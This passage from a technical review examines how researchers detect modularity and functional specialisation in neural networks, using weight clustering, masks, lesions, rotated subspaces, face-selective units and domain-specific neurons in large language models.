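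Studies of language models during training have not found a simple rise and fall like ResNet-50's. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) tracked a group of neurons in Pythia with unusual activation patterns. These neurons became distinct within the first 25,000 of about 143,000 training steps and then stabilised. *TopK Language Models* (2025) studied a transformer that keeps only the largest activations in some layers, and its most specialised neurons became more specialised as training went on.

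The nearest parallel comes from a multilingual model in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025). Neurons that identify particular concepts were concentrated in the first layer before training, and became more so over the first 1,000 steps. By step 100,000 they had spread across the layers in a different pattern. The paper's explanation is that the model first relies on surface clues, such as the same word appearing in several texts. That resembles the crude shortcuts Ranadive and colleagues propose for ResNet-50, but learning can't have created all of the concentration, since some existed before training.

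## When a network counts as modular

Leavitt and Morcos trained accurate networks whose units had very little class selectivity. Such a network might still have separate parts for separate jobs, depending on what counts as a part. Researchers have mainly used three definitions: a group of units with strong connections to one another, a set of weights that a particular subtask needs, and a component whose removal produces a double dissociation. These definitions often give different results for the same network.

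### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a trained network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and each weight is a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They divide the nodes into *k* clusters, usually 12, and calculate the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \dfrac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$

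For each cluster $X_i$, the numerator is the total strength of the links that leave the cluster, and the denominator is the total strength of all links attached to its units. Links inside the cluster count twice in the denominator, once for each end. If the denominator is 100 and the links leaving the cluster have a total strength of 30, the cluster adds 0.3 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by *k* gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that leads out of it. A network made of 12 disconnected pieces would have an n-cut of 0.

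Finding the best division would take too long, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering, which places strongly linked units close together in space and then groups neighbouring points. The procedure needs only the weights, not any images.

Any uneven set of weights contains some clusters by chance. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat this 50 times (100 times for the ImageNet networks). Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The table shows some of the results. Dropout silences random units during training, and pruning deletes most of the weights, here 90%.

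| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut after shuffling | More clustered than the shuffles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | Yes, 5 of 5 networks |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | No, 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout only | 8.84 | 8.28 | No, 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | Yes, 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | Yes |
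| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | Yes |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | Yes |

Trained networks are often only slightly more clustered than their shuffled versions. In ResNet-50, about 34% of a cluster's link strength leads outside it, compared with 35% after shuffling. In the fully connected network, which is clearly more clustered than its shuffles, 70% still leads outside. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The raw n-cut is also a poor way to compare designs. Inception-v3 has the lowest n-cut, probably because it is built from parallel branches, and shuffling barely changes the value.

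Clusters seem to come from learning. Fully connected networks trained on random images with random labels became more clustered than their shuffles only when the dataset was small enough to memorise. The task matters too. Filan and colleagues put two handwritten digits side by side and trained some networks to give the last digit of their sum, which requires reading each digit separately. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the gap was much smaller (8.92 against 9.04).

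Finding a cluster does not show that it does a particular job. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested for this by lesioning the clusters, one layer at a time. As a control, they lesioned 19 random sets of units, each the same size as the cluster and in the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important for accuracy. The average cluster mattered more than a random set in VGG-16, but not in ResNet18.

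Removing a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random set of units did, so the clusters did not serve particular classes. But in most of the networks tested, a single synthesised image could excite a whole cluster more strongly than it could excite a random set, which suggests that the units in a cluster respond to related features. If these clusters are modules, they process some kind of input rather than recognise a class such as dogs or buses.

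### The weights that a subtask needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) define a module by its function. They look for modules among the weights because two tasks can use the same unit through different incoming weights.

One way to find the module for a subtask is to train a network on the full task, freeze its weights, and then train a mask on the subtask. The mask assigns each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. Training rewards good performance on the subtask and penalises every weight kept, so weights that the subtask doesn't need drop out. In the end, the mask either keeps each weight unchanged or deletes it. It can't rescale weights, because that would let it alter the network's function instead of finding it. The remaining weights are the module for the subtask.

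Choosing which weights to delete is a kind of training, so a mask could in principle create a circuit that the intact network never uses. The inverted mask is a better test because it removes the module and keeps everything else, as an ordinary lesion does.

Csordás and colleagues look for specialisation, which means using different weights for different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights wherever the same function is needed. They trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction, and found some specialisation in the hidden layers. When they kept only the addition weights of a feedforward network, it tended to add even when the instruction was to multiply.

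Reuse was another matter. In the double-addition task, a network receives four numbers and must report *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same adder for both. Instead it learned addition twice:

| Weights removed | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
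| Those needed for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% |

The separation was even clearer in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Removing the weights for one pair reduced accuracy on that pair to 2% and left accuracy on the other at 99% or more.

These are double dissociations, yet the two parts do the same job. The network is highly modular if modules are parts that can be damaged separately, but not if they must be reusable components, like functions in a computer program. Csordás and colleagues attribute the duplication to routing. To share one adder, the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send the two answers to different places. An ordinary layer has to do this with the same weights that transform the numbers, so learning a second adder is apparently easier.

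They also found weights that are needed for only one image class. They trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, so that the masks would remove weights needed only for that class. Accuracy on the missing class then dropped sharply, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly, both in a simple convolutional network and in a 110-layer ResNet. Without its airplane weights, a network tended to mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

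Later studies give more evidence of reuse, at least in transformers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that two language tasks with a similar structure share about 78% of the attention heads involved (a head is one of several parallel parts of an attention layer). *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studies ten ways of editing a string of symbols and finds that similar operations use overlapping components, and that the components for different operations can be combined to perform more complex ones. Attention moves information between positions in the input, which may ease the routing problem. But these studies look at whole components, and two tasks could share a head while relying on different weights inside it.

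Later evidence on specialisation agrees with the findings of Csordás and colleagues. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found that vision and language models often solve parts of a task in subnetworks that an experimenter can remove without disabling the others. The training method also matters. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) used a penalty on weights to produce subnetworks that they could recombine without retraining.

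### Double dissociation between groups of units

An experimenter looking for a double dissociation can remove weights, as above, or units. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) removed units from six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each question came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they estimated which MLP neurons contributed most to the difference between the answers and selected the top 0.1%.

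They then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the other version of the question and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains. The pattern held for each domain and each model. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else, so similar vocabulary within a domain probably doesn't explain the finer divisions.

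This is strong evidence that groups of units in large language models can be functionally separate, but it doesn't show how much of each model is shared. The selection method finds neurons that respond differently to the two versions of a question, so it would miss a neuron that both versions need equally.

### Separate directions instead of separate units

Lesions to units can also miss modules completely. Consider a tiny network that receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has to report both. It has two hidden units and, for simplicity, no rectifier. The obvious solution is to let one unit carry *a* and the other carry *b*. But the network could equally well use

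$h_1 = \dfrac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \dfrac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$

Nothing is lost, because the output layer can recover *a* as $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and *b* as $(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

Suppose *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1 at random, and the network guesses whenever a recovered value is zero. If we set $h_1$ to zero, the recovered values become $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$. Both are correct when *a* and *b* differ and zero when they match, so accuracy falls to 75% on each function. Setting $h_2$ to zero also gives 75% on each, so neither lesion separates the functions.

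Removing the direction that carries *a*, which is an equal mixture of the two units, leaves $h_1 = b/\sqrt{2}$ and $h_2 = -b/\sqrt{2}$. The recovered value of *a* is then always zero, so accuracy on *a* falls to chance (50%), while *b* is still recovered exactly and its accuracy stays at 100%. Removing the direction for *b* does the reverse.

The wiring criterion also does not detect the separation in the mixed version, even though the two versions give identical outputs for every input. With one unit per number, the graph splits into two disconnected halves and has an n-cut of 0. In the mixed version, all eight weights are equally strong, and every division into two clusters has an n-cut of at least 1, where 1 means that half the link strength crosses between clusters.

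Saha and colleagues turn this idea into a hierarchy. They look for a matrix *Q* that converts a layer's activations *h* into new coordinates *z* = *Qh*, which they split into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. The hierarchy has three levels, depending on what *Q* may do:

- **Units.** *Q* can only reorder the units, so each block is a group of units.
- **Rotated subspaces.** *Q* can rotate the space of activations but must preserve all lengths and angles. This is enough for the two-unit example.
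- **General linear maps.** *Q* can also stretch and skew the space, as long as the operation is reversible.

The last level matters when two functions use directions that are not at right angles. Suppose *a* lies along (1, 0) and *b* along (0.6, 0.8), so the activations are (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*). Removing the second coordinate leaves 0.6*b* mixed with *a*. No rotation can give each function its own block, but a skewed map can use *a* and *b* as coordinates, so that removing one leaves the other unchanged.

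A separation that works at one level also works at every level below it in the list, so the most restrictive level at which separation works describes how the network arranges the two functions.

### Lesions in recurrent networks

To score a double dissociation, Saha and colleagues use an index:

$\text{index} = \max\big(0,\; \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\big)$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the drops in accuracy that each lesion causes on the function it targets, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the drops each causes on the other function. The index compares the smaller intended effect with the larger side effect.

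In one experiment, recurrent networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a signal indicated. Intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The index is the weaker intended effect (0.314) minus the worse side effect (0.036), or about 0.28. This is fairly high here, because guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so a lesion that reduces the network to guessing cannot score above 0.37.

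The main experiment used networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues compared two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the rectifier, and others used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. Both kinds exceeded 95% accuracy on every task.

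In softplus networks, 74% of units were specialised, meaning that their activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. Lesioning those groups gave an index of 0.59, which rose to 0.73 with a rotation. This is close to the maximum, since a network that responded in random directions would still be right about 20% of the time. The general linear map scored slightly lower, at 0.70. It can do everything a rotation can, so the difference must come from an imperfect search.

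In tanh networks, only 30% of units were specialised, and removing them produced an index of 0.00 because the side effects cancelled the intended ones. A search for better groups of units reached only 0.08, but a rotation gave 0.37 and a general linear map 0.47. Changing the activation function therefore changed where the modules were. The tanh networks kept the two tasks partly separate, in directions that combined multiple units.

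### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also applied the hierarchy to pretrained models, but with a weaker test. In vision models they looked for one subspace for content (what a picture shows) and another for style (texture, colours and artistic manner). In language models they looked for subspaces for syntax and meaning. They checked which inputs lay close together in each subspace, rather than removing it and testing the model. A good style subspace should place pictures in the same style near each other, whatever they show.

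| Network | Functions | Test | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus recurrent | Opposite direction, stronger stimulus | Lesion (index) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh recurrent | Opposite direction, stronger stimulus | Lesion (index) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh recurrent | Motion, colour | Lesion (index) | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |
| Swin-Base (vision) | Style, content | Retrieval (ratio) | 1.1, 1.0 | 7.2, 2.6 | 16.1, 5.3 |
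| GPT-2 XL (language) | Syntax, meaning | Retrieval (advantage) | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.79 |

For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, a score of 16.1 means that a picture's nearest neighbours shared its style about 16 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. A score of 1 means no separation. For GPT-2 XL, the score compares how often the right sentence ranks first in the intended subspace and in the other one. It ranges from 0 (the intended subspace has no advantage) to 1 (the right sentence never ranks first in the other subspace).

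VGG networks and most transformers followed the same pattern as Swin-Base. ResNets were the exception. Even with a general linear map, both of ResNet-50's ratios were only about 1.2. Skip connections alone can't explain this, because Swin and the other vision transformers have them too.

The abstract describes the vision and language results as dissociations under ablation, but retrieval shows only that a layer's information can be sorted into two subspaces, not that the model depends on them separately. In the motion and colour experiment, for example, a standard regression method found one direction that predicted the motion evidence well and another that predicted the colour evidence well, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues say the missing experiment is to remove the content subspace and see whether a model loses object recognition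 but can still judge textures.

The zeros for GPT-2 XL also don't contradict Han and colleagues. The retrieval tests used the output of a late layer, averaged over all the tokens in a sentence. In a transformer this is the residual stream, whose coordinates are not MLP neurons. The functions tested also differ, since Han and colleagues put syntax and word meaning in the same domain.

### "No specialised units, so no modules"

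A common argument against modularity runs as follows:

1. If a network is modular, different functions rely on different groups of units.
2. In this network, no groups of units are specialised.
3. Therefore this network is not modular.

The argument is valid, but premise 1 is false if a module is a part that one can damage without harming other functions. The two-unit network is a theoretical counterexample, and the tanh networks are an empirical one. Premise 2 is true of the tanh networks, at least for the two tasks tested, but removing the right directions damages one task without harming the other.

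Premise 2 often rests on weak evidence too. Researchers tend to infer it from a lack of selectivity, but a group of units can be a module even if none of its members is selective, as with the pair that identified the animal in the toy modular layer. Establishing premise 2 requires lesioning groups of units.

A defender could keep premise 1 by defining modules as groups of units. The conclusion would then be correct but much narrower. It would still matter in a brain, where an injury damages neighbouring cells and separate wiring saves space. It would matter less in an artificial network, where an experimenter who knows the right directions can remove them as easily as units.

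### Could a flexible map find modules anywhere?

Allowing more kinds of map makes modules easier to find, and with enough freedom one could find them in any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for a related method, in which researchers match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. To test a match, researchers copy part of the network's state from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map between states and steps can be any reversible function, then under mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In practice, reversible maps scored 100% on a grammatical task in untrained language models with random weights.

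Testing on new inputs only partly solves this problem. Saha and colleagues fitted their maps on one set of trials and lesioned the recurrent networks on 500 others per task, which rules out a map that only memorised its examples. But a sufficiently powerful map could carry out the computation itself, including on new inputs.

The map therefore needs limits. A linear map can only form weighted sums of the activations, so it can't perform a complicated computation that the network hasn't already done. Saha and colleagues also limit how unevenly the map can stretch different directions, since extreme stretching could magnify tiny accidental differences. Even so, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

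Several controls suggest that the maps were not inventing the separation:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Motion and colour, correct targets | Index 0.26 |
| Random maps with the same amount of stretching | Index 0.001 |
| Maps fitted to shuffled targets | Index 0.01 |
| Two tasks that share a computation, softplus networks | Index at most 0.05 |
| Two tasks that share a computation, tanh networks | Index at most 0.002 |

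The random maps are the weakest control, because a search can find things that random guesses miss. The most convincing control uses pairs of tasks that ought to share the same mechanism. One pair required judging which of two stimuli was stronger, with or without a delay between them. The search could not separate such tasks, even though it was just as flexible as before and Saha and colleagues reported its best result over all settings. In the vision model, maps fitted to shuffled content and style labels also separated almost nothing.

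Some doubts remain because, in the vision experiments, a few maps stretched some directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so the limit on stretching was sometimes loose. A learned direction can also have effects that the network doesn't normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when researchers copy activations between inputs. The chosen direction can combine two others, one that tracks a feature but doesn't affect the output and one that is normally inactive but would affect the output if activated. Copying activations along the combined direction then changes the output through a pathway the network wasn't using.

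The objection applies least to the result for tanh networks on unrelated tasks, because a rotation alone gives an index of 0.37 and a rotation can't stretch anything. It applies more to the motion and colour result, which appears only with a general linear map.

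## Groups of units specialised for one task

Some networks develop separate groups of units for separate tasks through ordinary training. Experimenters can find these groups without rotating the activation space, and can learn what each one does by switching them off one at a time. Much of this work began with faces, because researchers have long disagreed about whether the brain's face regions need a built-in mechanism.

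### Faces and objects in one network

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise faces, objects, or both. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other. Those trained on both developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although they could have used the same units. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," co-author Nancy Kanwisher says in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*.

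One VGG16 network was trained on both face and object recognition, learning to identify 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. The researchers ranked units by how much removing them harmed each task. In the last convolutional layer, they defined the face units as the top 20% for faces, about 100 of the 512 units, and chose the object units in the same way. The separation between the two tasks was especially clear in this layer, while the early layers did more general visual processing.

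In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025), removing the face units lowered accuracy on faces from 92.5% to 30.5%, a loss of about two thirds, and removing the object units lowered accuracy on objects from 52.3% to 21.2%, a loss of about three fifths. (The paper gives the first drop as 59.8 points, but the accuracies it reports give 62.1.) An accuracy of 30.5% is still about 500 times what guessing among 1,714 people would give, so the rest of the layer still carries a lot of information about identity.

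The researchers chose units whose removal harms a task, so a large drop on that task is expected. A double dissociation also requires each lesion to spare the other task. Dobs and colleagues conclude from their lesions that the two systems are distinct. They found the same tendency for other visual categories, but to varying degrees, so the separation is neither unique to faces nor automatic.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used toy networks to study which conditions produce specialisation. Modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network's resources were limited. Dividing a network's wiring into modules did not guarantee specialisation. Faces and objects are plausibly separable in this sense, since the details that distinguish two people help little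 in telling a chair from a car.

A network can also learn a good deal about faces without a separate system for them. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes networks initially trained only on objects. The experimenters then retrained only the final layer to recognise 1,000 people. The networks learned the task, so the earlier layers must already have contained usable information about identity. Like humans, the networks had particular trouble with upside-down faces. In the final layer, some units were specialised for faces or objects and others served both.

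### Groups that form without labels

The VGG16's training labels divided its work into two tasks, so the labels might have caused the face units to form. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) tested this in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* by training an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without labels.

They used a method called Barlow Twins. The network receives two distorted copies of each photograph and turns each copy into a list of numbers. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across a batch of photographs, between number *i* for the first copies and number *j* for the second copies. Training minimises

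$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$

The first term is smallest when each number is the same in both copies, and the second is smallest when different numbers carry different information. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, neither of which uses class labels.

To find selective units, Prince and colleagues borrowed the localizer, a test that neuroscientists use to find face regions in brain scans:

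1. Show the network 288 grey pictures from each of five categories (faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters) and 144 scrambled pictures.
2. For each unit, use a statistical test to compare its responses to faces with its responses to each of the other kinds of picture.
3. Call the unit face-selective only if it responds significantly more to faces in every comparison.

They repeated this for bodies, scenes and words. Because a significant difference can still be small, they also tried requiring a unit's mean response to its preferred category to be at least twice its mean response to each other category, which corresponds to a selectivity index of at least 0.33. The units selected by the two rules had very similar response patterns. Unlike most studies of channels, this one counts each position in a convolutional channel as a separate unit, so a channel could be face-selective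 in the middle of the picture but not at the edge.

In the first fully connected layer of the trained network, 35.7% of units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained AlexNet, 14.6% of units did, which fits the evidence in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* that random weights can produce useful responses. But the preferences in the untrained network were about half as strong and, unlike those in the trained network, did not carry over to a second set of pictures.

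### Lesions to the unlabelled network

The network had never learned any class names, so Prince and colleagues froze it and used labels to train a simple readout on its last hidden layer. The readout's top five predictions included the correct class for 61.5% of images. They then set all the face-selective units in seven layers to zero, measured the change for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and did the same for the other three groups.

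ImageNet has no class for faces, but removing the face units lowered accuracy on several dog breeds and on objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Removing the scene units lowered accuracy on places and large objects. Prince and colleagues used half of the test images to pick the ten classes most harmed by removing the face units, then measured the change in accuracy on the other half. Removing the face units lowered accuracy on these classes by 53.2 points, while removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points. The other groups showed similar contrasts.

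Across all 1,000 classes, the effects of the face and scene lesions had a correlation of −0.21. If both lesions had simply weakened the network, they would probably have impaired performance on the same difficult classes, making the correlation positive. Removing the same number of random units from the same layers spread the damage much more evenly across the classes.

Groups in earlier layers also feed groups for the same category in later layers. When Prince and colleagues switched off the face units in the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell much more than its response to other categories.

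Accuracy tended to fall most on the classes that had activated a group most before the lesion, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and change in accuracy. Prince and colleagues take this to mean that strong activation indicates a functional role. Zeroing very active units may instead disturb the network more. The random lesions don't rule this out, because they matched the number of units but not the size of the disturbance, which Kousar and Zia's shuffled lesions do match.

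The study shows that selective units can form without labels, because the face and scene units existed before the network had any. An AlexNet trained with labels developed such units too. Labels may still have had an indirect influence, since ImageNet's creators collected its photographs class by class. Other kinds of training can also affect selective units. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, used a similar localizer to find units for faces, bodies, places and words, and studied how experience with language changes them.

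### Retraining after a lesion

Miao and Dobs also tested whether the VGG16 trained on faces and objects could still perform its tasks without its specialised units after retraining. They removed the face units, the object units or both, then retrained the network on one or both tasks. In some runs they removed the units only at the start, so the units could recover, while in others they kept them switched off throughout.

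Accuracy recovered fully on every retrained task, and sometimes exceeded its original level, even when both groups of units stayed off permanently. The original network therefore needed the specialised units, but the tasks can be performed without them. However, the lesions covered only the last convolutional layer, so the retrained network could still use the 12 convolutional layers before it.

Where the units were free to recover, Miao and Dobs lesioned the original groups again after retraining to test whether those groups had regained their specialisation. The object units largely had, since removing them did about as much harm as before. The original face units regained more of their role when the network retrained on both tasks than when it retrained on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that reusing the old units is the fastest way to recover when the training problem is hard.

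Where the face units stayed off, face recognition must have come to rely on other units. Miao and Dobs infer that it had not taken over the object units, because removing those units still harmed object recognition about as much as before. This inference is weak, since a unit could support face recognition while still supporting object recognition. Measuring face recognition accuracy after removing the object units would test this more directly. They also did not look for new face-selective units, so the recovered ability could depend on a new specialised group or be spread over many units.

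### Early evidence from transformers

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, looked for similar groups among MLP neurons in two transformers: ViT-Base, which classifies images, and Mistral 7B, a language model. They scored each neuron by comparing its average activity on one type of input with its activity on a broad sample. The types were 20 broad image classes for ViT-Base, such as fish and insects, and kinds of text for Mistral, such as code and medical papers. For each type, they then removed the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy on that type had fallen by a set amount.

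In ViT-Base, the side effects were mainly on related classes. For example, removing neurons for fish also tended to harm recognition of aquatic mammals and reptiles. When Pochinkov and colleagues removed enough neurons to cut accuracy on the target class by 80% instead of 50%, the damage became much less selective. In Mistral, removing neurons for medical papers lowered scores on exam questions about anatomy and clinical knowledge. But removing neurons for philosophy papers harmed the model's predictions of European Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons for those proceedings did.

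They also measured what share of the neurons selected for one type was selected for another. The pattern of overlaps looked similar in untrained, randomly initialised copies of the models. An untrained model can't have learned separate functions, so much of the overlap probably reflects similarity between the inputs. Two kinds of text that share many words, for example, will activate many of the same neurons even when the weights are random. Training changed the pattern in sensible ways, such as by increasing the overlap between the two vehicle classes, but overlap is still poor evidence of modularity unless it is compared with the overlap in an untrained model.

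Trained models differed more clearly from random ones in how their selected neurons were grouped. Pochinkov and colleagues divided each layer's neurons into equal-sized groups with similar incoming weights, and found that the neurons selected for one type of input fell into fewer groups in trained models than in random ones. The effect was strongest in the early layers of ViT-Base and in the early and late layers of Mistral.

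### Reasoning and language in large models

The localizer has had mixed success in language models. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied it to 11 language models and five vision-language models. To find units for reasoning about other minds, they contrasted ten stories about a person with an outdated belief against ten about an outdated photograph, which involve the same logic but no mind. For mathematics, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones.

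Setting the top 1% of units to zero did not harm performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most harm. Removing units chosen with the sums also harmed performance on stories about beliefs more than removing units chosen with the stories did.

Han and colleagues, whose lesions did separate language from three kinds of reasoning, instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. For an original question such as "The keys on the table" (which needs "are") and an alternative such as "The key on the table" (which needs "is"), a neuron's score is

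$\text{score} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial z}$

where $z$ is its activation and $m$ is how strongly the model favours the original answer over the alternative. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to $m$, the neuron scores 1. A neuron that detects the plural but has no influence on the verb scores 0.

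Of all the neurons in either task's top set, 12.9% were in both sets when the two tasks came from the same domain, compared with 3.0% when they came from different domains. Random sets of this size would share about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. When Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters using only these overlaps, the clusters closely matched the four domains.

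The lesion results vary a lot between domains. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when neurons identified on one task are lesioned and the model is tested on another. "Swapped" means that each neuron received its activation from the other version of the question. The swapped figures are averages over six models, while the zeroing figures are for only one of the six, Qwen2.5-32B, whose swapping results were close to the average.

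| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Tasks | Swapped, same domain | Swapped, other domains | Zeroed, same domain | Zeroed, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The average drop of 25.9 points for tasks in the same domain depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. For social reasoning, the difference between the same domain and other domains was not statistically significant across the six models.

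Swapping also introduces evidence for the wrong answer, as well as removing information. Zeroing the same neurons did much less harm, so Qwen2.5-32B could usually still answer without them. The neurons clearly influence answers in their own domain, but the evidence that they are necessary is weaker.

Swapping barely changes a neuron that responds alike to both versions of a question, so it could hide an arithmetic neuron's role in grammar. Setting the neuron to zero would reveal that role. Zeroing did less than one point of damage to other domains, so the separation isn't just a product of the swapping method.

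Han and colleagues' other controls address the choice of tasks and the number of neurons:

- **Similar wording.** Questions about physics share words like "glass" and "floor", which could explain the shared neurons. But the best of four measures of similarity between the prompts recovered the four domains much less well than the neuron overlaps did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, it scored 0.39 against 0.78.
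- **More neurons.** In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points in the same domain and 16.6 in other domains. The neurons with the highest scores are the most specialised, and those further down the ranking are more widely shared.

They report no lesions to random neurons. Lesions chosen for other domains are a partial substitute, because they remove the same number of neurons and those neurons do matter for something.

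Two differences could explain why Jamaa and colleagues found no separation. They selected units by how strongly they responded, whereas Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on the answer. They also lesioned the outputs of whole transformer blocks, not MLP neurons, and separate functions in those outputs may occupy subspaces that don't line up with single units. Testing both selection methods on the same MLP neurons would show which difference matters.

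Han and colleagues argue that separate groups reduce interference, because learning about one domain is then less likely to overwrite what was learned about another. Their experiments don't test this directly. One test would be to train models on domains that conflict to different degrees and see whether greater conflict produces greater separation. Saving energy, an influential explanation for specialisation in brains, can't be the only reason for specialisation, because language models also specialise and nothing in their training rewards low activity.

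### How the dissociations compare

The sizes of these effects can't be ranked against each other, because the studies choose units and measure damage in different ways.

| Study | Basis for choosing units | Units removed | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Dobs (VGG16) | Harm to the task when removed | 20% of one layer | −62 points on faces, −31 on objects |
| Prince and colleagues (AlexNet) | Stronger response to one category | All that pass the test, in seven layers | −53 points on the ten classes hit hardest by the face lesion |
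| Pochinkov and colleagues (ViT-Base) | More activity on one class | About 12.5% of MLP neurons | Fixed in advance |
| Jamaa and colleagues (16 models) | Stronger response in one condition | 1% of block outputs | No worse than random units |
| Han and colleagues (six models) | Estimated effect on the answer | 0.1% of MLP neurons | −26 points on other tasks in the domain |

Miao and Dobs test each group on the task used to select it, which makes a large effect more likely. Han and colleagues' test is harder because they select neurons with one task and measure the damage on another, but swapping increases that damage. Pochinkov and colleagues remove neurons until the intended effect reaches its target, so only the side effects are informative.

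Comparing intended effects with side effects within each study is more useful. The contrast is sharpest for the face units in the unlabelled AlexNet and the language neurons in large language models. It is weaker for social reasoning and for related image classes in ViT-Base, where removing the neurons for one class often impairs recognition of similar classes. A fair comparison of the designs would use the same pair of tasks in each network, choose units on one set of examples and test them on another, and report how each lesion affects both tasks, alongside the effects of lesions to random units that disturb the network equally.

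## How skip connections change internal organisation

Skip connections give information more than one route through a network. A lesion that blocks one route leaves others open, so the same experiment can mean different things in a ResNet and in a plain network. Skip connections might also change what the units respond to, but this is harder to establish because networks with and without them usually differ in other ways too.

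### Eight paths through three blocks

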